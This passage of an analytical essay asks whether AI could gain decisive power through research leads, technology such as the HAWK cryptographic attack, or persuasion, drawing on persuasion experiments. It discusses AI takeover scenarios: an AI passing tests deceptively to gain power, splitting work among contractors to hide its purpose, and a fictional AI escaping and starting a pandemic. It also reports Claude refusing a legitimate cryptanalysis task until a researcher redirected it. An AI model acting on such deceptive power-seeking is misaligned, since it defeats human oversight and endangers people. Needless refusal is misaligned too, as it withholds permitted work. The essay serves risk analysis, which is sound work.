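Secrets can also leak, as Britain found when it tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies could do better, because they are much smaller than a national economy and need to keep their secrets for a much shorter time. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build its first atomic bomb. But if spying sped up as much as research did, a one-year lead would be as hard to keep as a lead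 of decades is today. Kokotajlo expects spying to speed up much less, since human institutions would still be doing it. Overall, he gave a probability of at least 30% that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The argument is weaker for a lead of six months, which is what remains of the leader's one-year lead midway through Kokotajlo's main scenario. Kokotajlo equates six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and it would reach 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast. In the scenario, much of the speed comes from AI, which raises every project's rate of innovation. Without that help, a six-month lead might be equivalent to little more than six months during the Industrial Revolution.

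The growth scenarios from earlier give a rough idea of how much a six-month lead would be worth in human-led research:

| | ECI gain per year | ECI lead | Effective compute, leader vs rival | Task length, leader vs rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 17 | 8.5 | × 3.7 | × 3.2 |
| Slowdown | 7 | 3.6 | × 1.7 | × 1.6 |

The last column uses the rule that each 5-point gain doubles the length of tasks an AI can manage. In the boom, if the rival's AI could handle a week's work, the leader's could handle about three weeks' work. In the slowdown, the leader's could handle about a week and a half's work, and its lead would be barely larger than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Neither gap looks like the difference between the navies of 1850 and 1880. A rival with more chips could also make up for some of the gap by running more copies of its AI.

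A small lead could still matter if only the leader had crossed a dangerous threshold. Suppose one model can design a virus that vaccines don't stop, and a model 4 points below it can't. Only the leader would then have that ability for six months, in both the slowdown and the boom. Slower progress narrows the gap in ability, but doesn't give others more time to respond once the leader has crossed the threshold. It helps mainly by giving them longer to prepare beforehand. So we need to measure the lead in time as well as in general ability, and compare that time with how long it takes to patch computers or develop a vaccine.

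### Can defenders keep up?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that society can adapt. They distinguish *capability* (what an AI can do) from *power* (its ability to change its environment). They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but think people can keep this from giving AI dangerous amounts of power.

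Their main reason is that organisations adopt new technology slowly, however fast it improves. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Organisations also try out a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked it to fetch some quickly, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory.

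This is persuasive about accidents and obvious misbehaviour, but less reassuring about an AI that wants more power, since it could get that power by behaving well and passing the tests. In one of Sotala's scenarios, an AI officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by ignoring it. The AI ends up in charge without having escaped. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deceptive AI as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to hand power to AI quickly.

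The argument from slow adoption doesn't cover deliberate attacks either. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted what Kapoor and Narayanan said about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan agree in their response, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They say the risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

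Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders often gain more from AI than attackers do. Automatic tools for finding security holes have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them for free. Defenders benefited most, because they had better access to their own systems and could fix holes before attackers found them. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend defences that work whether or not AI is involved, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They also estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. If so, defenders and attackers everywhere would soon have AI nearly as good as the leader's, although companies may be keeping better models to themselves.

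However, slow adoption is a problem for defenders too. A hospital has to pay for new security software, test it and train its staff, while an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and that government efforts to make society more resilient have been underwhelming. They write that when the first internet worms appeared, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Society recovered because the damage was limited, but it might not get the same chance to learn from an engineered pandemic.

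*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be recognisable in 2035. It treats biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic risk. It also argues that events have already disproved, or soon will disprove, their predictions that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. To refute premise 2, therefore, defenders would have to keep pace in every field where a single failure could kill millions, not just on average.

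### Harm without a decisive moment

The scenarios so far involve one system, or one group of copies, that gets ahead of its opponents. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a route to catastrophe that requires no such lead. The usual *decisive* hypothesis is that a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

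Kasirzadeh explains this by treating the economy, politics and the military as connected systems. A disturbance in one can spread to the others and grow through feedback. For example, if governments respond to unrest with more AI surveillance, citizens may resist, which leads to still more surveillance and weaker democratic institutions. The damage may stay manageable until it passes a threshold, after which the whole system changes quickly.

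In a thought experiment set in 2040, AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. No single AI plans this, and most of the harm comes from people using AI for their own purposes. The scenario therefore doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement or a superhuman AI with aims of its own.

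The thought experiment shows that gradual change isn't automatically safe, because people can adapt to each problem separately and still miss their combined effect. It doesn't show that collapse is likely, since societies also repair damage, and Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process includes temporary recoveries. The outcome depends on whether new harms arrive faster than institutions can deal with them. The thought experiment assumes that they do, but doesn't measure it. Narayanan and Kapoor take gradual harms such as inequality and the decline of the free press very seriously, but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

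## Could it gain dangerous power by developing technology?

Gradual harm of this kind doesn't depend on any one invention. A more familiar fear is that an AI, or whoever owns it, will invent a technology that nobody else can resist. That would require someone to make a discovery, turn it into a design, test the design, build it in useful quantities and deploy it before others respond. Research ability helps most with the first two steps, and how much it helps with the rest depends on the technology.

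| Step | What software requires | What physical technology requires |
|---|---|---|
| Find a result | Thought and computing power | Thought, and often new laboratory data |
| Design something that uses it | Thought and computing power | Thought, plus simulation where the theory is good enough |
| Test it | A computer, often for only a few hours | Laboratories, skilled staff and time |
| Build it | Copying a file | Factories, materials, money and workers |
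| Deploy it before others respond | Access to a network | Transport, sites and usually human helpers |

Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each step on any path from AI to catastrophe, and they warn against treating exceptional performance on a cognitive task as proof of the whole path. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success, a project would complete them all only about a third of the time. They also point out that blocking one route can leave others open. With three such projects, all independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 70%. Real projects would be less independent, since they might share a laboratory, a bank account or a mistaken theory.

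### Results in mathematics and computer science

In mathematics, AI now does the first step well and cheaply. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents new results that an early version of its Astra model found on ten open problems. The computation for all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model. People then prepared the papers with the model's help. Finally, the model rewrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

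On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. Most came from a single fixed procedure. The average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some famous problems in the collection, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately, and a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

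People seem to have done very little of this work. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. But OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't see how much guidance they contained.

The model produced roughly one group of publishable results for every eleven problems. That is an excellent rate in mathematics, where a failed attempt takes a few hours of computing and a proof checker can often identify the successes. The same rate would waste far more work in a field where each attempt occupied a team of chemists for six months.

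A famous theorem can also be far from a useful design. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity, meaning that a solution can break down within a finite time. The company had started work on the problem only a week earlier. Engineers use these equations to design aircraft, but knowing that a solution can break down doesn't show them how to design a better wing. The human contribution to the proof is also in dispute. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. If the model benefited from that research, it did less of the work on the proof than the one-week timetable suggests.

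The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an even clearer case of a discovery without a use. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with *n*. On 16 October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that.

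According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, Anthropic's model found its core algorithm without human input, and OpenAI's algorithm does more than the refutation requires, because it counts all the solutions instead of just checking whether one exists. OpenAI finished checking its proof in Lean the next day. The Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time limit than the paper, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes, but it still refutes the hypothesis. People did most of their work afterwards. Three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof readable, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

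The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly:

exp(n / √log n)

If we take this formula literally, a problem with 1,000 variables would need about e^380 steps, a number with 166 digits. Going from a thousand variables to a million raises √log n only from 2.6 to 3.7, so the exponent is still enormous. Anthropic's paper states that its result has no bearing on solving such problems in practice. The computer scientist Ryan Williams asked OpenAI early on whether the discovery threatened encryption, and the company was reasonably sure that it didn't. The discovery was therefore one of the most surprising in the history of computer science, but it gave neither company any new power over other people's computers.

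### A broken signature scheme

Anthropic's attack on HAWK got much further along the chain. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check, for example, that it is connected to a genuine website. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for an American standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding a serious weakness.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the Claude Mythos Preview model found a cryptographic weakness. Several agents worked together in a closed environment with mathematical software and published papers. The researcher who supervised them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this type of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management, such as advising them on how to keep track of ideas. One agent rejected the key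 idea as infeasible, but another saw how to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. The agents then wrote a program that carried out the full attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

The attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but hadn't settled whether HAWK had one that an attacker could find. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

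Here AI found a result, used it to design something and tested the design, all in two and a half days. This was possible because all three steps required only thought and computers. The work gave nobody power, since nobody had deployed HAWK. Anthropic also told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, a month before publishing.

Testing can be slow even without a laboratory. In a second project, Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack requires far too much data for anyone to run it, so people had to check the reasoning instead. The model took about a week to find the method, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, partly because they weren't specialists in cryptography.

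The AES project also depended on people to keep Claude working on the problem. Claude refused at first, saying that nobody could improve on existing attacks. A researcher told it to look for new ideas, and later stopped it from switching to an easier cipher. The researcher's messages were short and had no technical content, but the project would have ended early without them.

### When thought has to wait for the world

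None of these discoveries needed a laboratory, so they are weak evidence about physical technology. Some other recent AI results are more relevant. Genewein and colleagues mention a system that generates ideas for new medical uses of existing drugs and runs tournaments to select the best ones. It automates much of the thinking that comes before an experiment. But the winning idea is still a guess until somebody tests the drug on cells, animals or patients, which take just as long to respond when the idea came from an AI. Genewein and colleagues also mention an AI that improved the circuits of production chips. Engineers can test a circuit quite thoroughly in software, so AI can do more of the work there, but a factory still has to make the chip.

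Genewein and colleagues call this general problem the *embodied bottleneck*. An AI might propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms very quickly, but it could confirm them only as fast as physical experiments allow. Chemical reactions take time, and machines can move heavy things only so fast. Some systems, such as new organisms and the weather, are also too complex for anyone to simulate accurately for long. They discuss the bottleneck mainly as a limit on recursive self-improvement, but it applies equally to an AI trying to invent a weapon.

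A simple formula shows what superior intelligence would have to change:

total time = rounds × (thinking time + laboratory time) + production time

A round is a set of experiments that people can run at the same time, and the next round can't start until the results are in. Suppose, for illustration, that a human team needs 100 rounds, each with a week of thinking and two weeks in the laboratory, and then a year of production after the last round.

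| | Rounds | Thinking per round | Laboratory per round | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 100 | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 year | 6.8 years |
| Instant thinking | 100 | None | 2 weeks | 1 year | 4.8 years |
| A tenth of the rounds as well | 10 | None | 2 weeks | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| Laboratories twice as fast as well | 10 | None | 1 week | 1 year | 1.2 years |

Thinking infinitely fast saves only two years. Choosing much better experiments saves more than three, and after that production accounts for over two-thirds of the remaining time. An automated laboratory would help by working day and night and running more experiments in parallel. It would help less with experiments that must happen in sequence, and it wouldn't shorten the time a cell takes to divide.

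### How few experiments could be enough?

The main disagreement is therefore about how many rounds of experiments a superior mind would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it would need very few. Kraus (2025) sets out their reasons in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that in biochemistry, a superintelligence would use advanced simulations and "squeeze every drop of information" from existing observations. It would also make its technology robust enough to work despite any remaining uncertainty, and would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories and tools.

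The HAWK attack supports the claim that more can be learned from information that is already available. Everything about the scheme was public, yet experts had studied it for two years and missed something important. But mathematics is unusual because a scheme's definition contains all the information about its security. In biology, the crucial fact may not be in any existing data. If two theories make the same predictions about every experiment so far, even a perfect reasoner can't tell from those results which one is right.

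Simulation has a similar weakness. It works well where scientists know the relevant laws and have enough computing power to work out their consequences, as with circuits. Where they don't know the laws, a simulation only reproduces the assumptions of whoever wrote it. Where the laws are known but the system is chaotic, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. AI Impacts gives weather forecasting as an example of a task AI probably couldn't do much better than people, however intelligent it was.

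When thinking can't remove an uncertainty, the natural response is to overengineer. An engineer who doesn't know how much weight a bridge will carry can build it to hold several times the likely load. An AI could similarly choose a design that works whichever theory is true. But this requires knowing which changes make a design safer. More steel usually makes a bridge safer, whereas strengthening one part of a cell or a tiny machine made of molecules may stop another part from working, and the designer might find this out only by trying it.

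Building faster laboratories seems more promising, because better instruments have often sped up science. It also doesn't require recursive self-improvement, since the AI would be improving its equipment rather than itself. However, the AI would have to build the first fast laboratory using slow ones, and some experiments would still take as long as the reactions they measured.

Kraus accepts that these methods could greatly speed up research, but doubts that they would make it easy to invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. This last point matters because human-led research would probably produce a moderately superhuman AI long before it produced anything like the mind that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Their argument is strongest for that more powerful kind of AI, which is also the hardest for people to build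 alone.

The order of events in their book fits this. In the story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It invents the microscopic factories, the most extraordinary technology in the story, only after it has recursively improved itself into a true superintelligence. A plague that lasts for years, like Sable's, could easily kill ten million people, enough to count as a catastrophe on Sotala's definition. Premise 2 therefore requires only some harmful technology that a less exceptional AI could develop with ordinary laboratory work, not the strong claim about doing without experiments. Kraus replies to this part of the story that tighter security at laboratories would have made Sable's task harder.

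### Factories and helpers

Even a correct design is useless until somebody builds it, and AI Impacts offers reasons to think that a single brilliant mind would be bad at this. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted scientist of the time, worked on it. If new weapons take the work of a hundred thousand people, an AI somewhat smarter than one person shouldn't be able to outdo them.

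A hundred million copies of an AI would be a larger workforce than any weapons project has had, but they could take over only the desk work. Most people on the Manhattan Project built and operated industrial plants, and an AI without capable robots would need people for that.

It would also need those people's *tacit knowledge*, the things they know but have never written down. AI Impacts observes that a factory contains a lot of its builders' intellectual work, some of which even its owner may not have in words. People also learn by copying the habits of those around them. A model trained on text may therefore learn the theory of a process but still fail to make it work. AI Impacts thinks AI could probably learn these things too, if people gave it the opportunities they give one another. That seems right, but such learning takes time and requires cooperation.

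An AI with money could hire people who already had the knowledge. Contract laboratories and manufacturers regularly work for customers they have never met, and paying several of them would let the AI run more experiments in parallel. It would still have to wait for results when one experiment depended on another. Each extra helper might also become suspicious, talk to a colleague or turn down the order. To hide its purpose, the AI would have to divide the work so that nobody understood the whole, and then nobody could tell it when two parts didn't fit together.

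Secrecy would be less of a problem for a government or large company that used AI openly. It would already have laboratories, suppliers and experienced staff, and the suppliers and staff would regard the project as normal work. Premise 2 covers this case because it includes power held by the people who control an AI. Those people would still have to hide the project from their rivals, who might notice new factories, large orders for unusual materials or leading scientists suddenly missing from conferences. Rivals who noticed would have until production finished to respond.

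The best objection to the idea that an AI could gain dangerous power through a technology it needs in large quantities, such as a new generation of aircraft, is that production would be slow and visible. This objection is weaker where a small quantity could do great damage, which is one reason so many people worry about biology. Testing would still take time, and laboratories would still have a chance to notice what was happening, but there would be no need to spend a year building factories.

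AI Impacts imagines a brief golden age of science in which progress becomes "lightning fast", but only in fields where thinking was the main obstacle, unlike medicine, for example. If that is right, the risk from an AI that is superhuman at research will vary widely between fields. The AI might settle century-old questions in mathematics within hours but still need years to develop a drug.

### The software exception

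Software avoids most of these delays. If each of the 100 rounds in the earlier illustration took an hour on a computer, and production meant copying a file, the project would take about four days. That is comparable to the 60 hours Mythos Preview spent on HAWK.

AI can also do more ordinary work, such as building large programs quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. Before the HAWK project, Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit weaknesses in almost all the software it tried, including several major collections of cryptographic code. Those weaknesses were programmers' mistakes, whereas the flaw in HAWK was in the mathematics itself. A mathematical flaw is potentially more serious because it affects everyone who uses the scheme, however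 carefully they programmed it.

Anthropic says that within a year, language models went from failing against the simplest ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. After the HAWK result, Mythos Preview also found an attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, that takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The attack doesn't work on the full version of LEA, which has almost twice as many rounds of scrambling.

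So far, all the purely mathematical flaws Anthropic has described are in schemes that nobody uses or in simplified versions of real ones. The full versions of the main ciphers may be sound, in which case more intelligence wouldn't break them. AES has had more scrutiny than almost any other cipher. Anthropic is more concerned about the many less famous ciphers that protect modern systems and have had less attention than they deserve.

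A software attack also has to affect the physical world before it can kill anyone. It might do so through power grids, hospitals or weapons, but operators can disconnect many of these systems, run some by hand and repair the damage. Stealing money or secrets might be more useful to an AI in the long run, because it could pay for the laboratories and workers that physical technology requires. But the AI would still face all the delays of physical production.

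Software's greatest advantage for an attacker is speed, especially at the last step of the chain. Physical weapons are slow to produce, which gives defenders time, but an attacker can use a program as soon as it works, and the defenders are left with the slow work. Anthropic reports that people already struggle to sort, check and fix all the bugs that language models find. Replacing a flawed cryptographic scheme takes much longer. The effort to agree on standards that resist quantum computers, for example, has lasted nearly ten years.

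Defenders can use the same tools, as they did to find HAWK's weakness before anybody relied on it. A search like that costs around $100,000, so a government could afford to have every widely used cipher examined. If a search found a serious flaw, however, the government would have to keep it secret until millions of organisations had switched to another cipher.

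## Could it gain dangerous power by manipulating people?

Social manipulation, one of Sotala's crucial capabilities, might get an AI laboratories, money or a way out of a closed data centre. But "manipulation" can mean at least four things, and they differ in how much power they offer and what they require:

| Kind of influence | What it could yield | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading one person in one conversation | A changed opinion, a signature, a small payment | A few minutes of attention |
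| Shifting opinion across a population | Election results, new laws, public support for giving AI more freedom | Access to millions of people, and effects that last long enough to matter |
| Deceiving or recruiting particular people | Passwords, large payments, laboratory work, release from containment | The right targets, a convincing story, and nobody raising the alarm |
| Long relationships and dependence | Lasting influence over many decisions | Months or years of useful service, and people who stop checking |

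Nearly all the experiments concern the first kind. The others could yield far more power, but researchers know much less about them.

### One conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. One of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by nearly 12 points relative to a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations typically took about nine minutes. In a follow-up with another version of GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

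Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found no clear advantage for interactive messages or for messages tailored to the reader. Tailoring also helped little in the larger study, where giving the model personal information added less than half a point on average.

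A well-known experiment seemed to show that personal information makes AI much more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms, either with each other or with GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a human without it. Put another way, when one of the two was more persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than people.

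But the key comparison is between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it. The original paper reported a significant difference, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, which raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with the information was more persuasive than ordinary people, but not that the information was the reason.

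Comparing AI with ordinary people is also a weak test of its persuasiveness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with expert debaters in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The comparison group talked to an AI about something other than politics.

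| Persuader | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. The coaching helped them only slightly, if at all. The best debater's estimated effect was still 4 points below the AI's average.

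On this evidence, people have already built an AI that is superhuman at persuading strangers by text. That satisfies premise 1 for a narrow domain, but it doesn't mean the AI understands people better than a champion debater. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

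The extra words helped because they contained more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the slowed-down AI. The total number of claims was a very good predictor of how persuasive each type of persuader was, better than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. Inventing evidence would therefore not hurt an AI much in a single conversation, although it might if people checked later.

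Most of the effect was temporary. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Scale, training and prompts

The 2025 study suggests that a model's persuasiveness depends less on its size than on what developers do with it after its initial training, so progress may not depend mainly on the supply of chips. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points of persuasion. At that rate, persuasion would rise by about 1 point a year in the boom scenario, where training compute grows 4.5-fold annually, and by about half a point in the slowdown.

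By contrast, two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. A company would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same improvement from size alone. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among models that the big companies had trained for release.

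The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. Using 56,283 earlier conversations, they taught a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Frontier models gained only about 0.6 points. Training models to imitate the most successful conversations had no clear effect.

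Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence also made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from political psychology, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) attributes more of AI's persuasiveness to general progress in AI. The study tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two American policy issues. A conversation with an AI about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so newer models seem to be more persuasive.

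The prompt also made a large difference in their experiment. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence, which had worked so well in the British study, increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 to 20 points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. That 9-point drop was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the four models tested. Newer or more capable models weren't always more persuasive. Gemini 3, the newest of the four, did about as well as GPT-5 and somewhat worse than Claude.

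So people can make AI better at persuasion without recursive self-improvement. People led the research in these experiments, even when an AI scored possible replies. AIs doing the research might find better methods, but they would still have to test those methods in conversations with thousands of people and wait months to see whether the effect lasts.

### Is there a ceiling?

An AI more persuasive than any human might still gain little from that ability. AI Impacts suggests that it may not be possible to manipulate human behaviour much further than people already have, and that if advertising improved, people might soon get better at resisting it. Theories of communication also propose hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

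The 2025 study gives a rough idea of what current methods could achieve together. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with the best combination of training, prompt and personal information would move opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. That is a large effect for one short conversation. A 26-point shift could take someone from 30 out of 100, clearly opposed, to 56, barely in favour, but it would not make them devoted to the cause.

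An AI has little room to become more persuasive by adding more claims. In the expert study, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. Another 4 points would take about 110 claims in total. The AI was already writing around 1,900 words in a 14-minute conversation, which someone reading 240 words a minute would need about 8 minutes to read. Participants also had to think and type their replies.

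This limit applies only to one method. An AI might choose better arguments, talk to the same person many times, or wait until they have to make a decision. The gap between the AI and the best debater also shows that human performance isn't the ceiling. We can't tell from experiments with short conversations where the ceiling is, or whether an AI that understood people much better would far exceed today's results.

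### From opinions to actions

To gain power, an AI would have to change what people do, which is a somewhat separate skill from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a website and enter their name and email address. Compared with people who had discussed a neutral topic with an AI, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

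The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Facts and evidence were among the best ways to change opinions. They also got people to sign, but less effectively than the other seven strategies. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who hadn't already supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who had. An AI looking for helpers might therefore do better to find people who already sympathise with its cause than to convert those who don't.

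In the expert study, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised money for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. But manipulation doesn't always need a lasting effect, since a thief who persuades someone to reveal a password may need their cooperation only once.

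Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence people's views on public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while a comparison group read cards with similarly one-sided information.

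In one version, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it had a hidden goal but also instructions not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic in the first version and 9% in the second. Yet the two versions were about equally effective there, and both beat the cards at changing views and getting people to agree to sign a petition. Manipulative tactics helped in some other cases, such as getting people to switch supplements.

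The results also varied a lot by subject and country. Talking to the model made people more willing to stake a small bonus on their investment, but not clearly more willing to give up a bonus for a trial of the supplement. Results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries. An AI that is good at winning political arguments may therefore not be equally good at getting a bank employee to approve a transfer.

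In all of these experiments, people did far less than a dangerous AI would need them to do. The most anyone had to give up was a few pounds, and nobody had to break a rule, risk their job or harm someone else. Testing most of those things directly would be unethical, so this gap in the evidence will probably remain.

### Opinion across a population

Elections are a harder test than policy questions because people usually have firmer views about the candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved preferences by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that shift remained a month later. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris supporters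 moved almost 4 points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump AI, and Trump supporters moved 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one. Political advertising typically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people have the conversation:

average shift = share of people reached × share who finish the conversation × effect that remains

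Suppose a campaign reaches 20% of voters, half of them finish the conversation, and an effect of 2 points remains on election day. The average shift across all voters is 0.2 points. If the campaign could time every conversation so that a 12-point effect hadn't yet faded, the shift would be 1.2 points. These are points on an opinion scale, not votes, but shifts of this size could plausibly decide a very close election. They wouldn't let anyone control the result of most elections, and the other side could use AI too.

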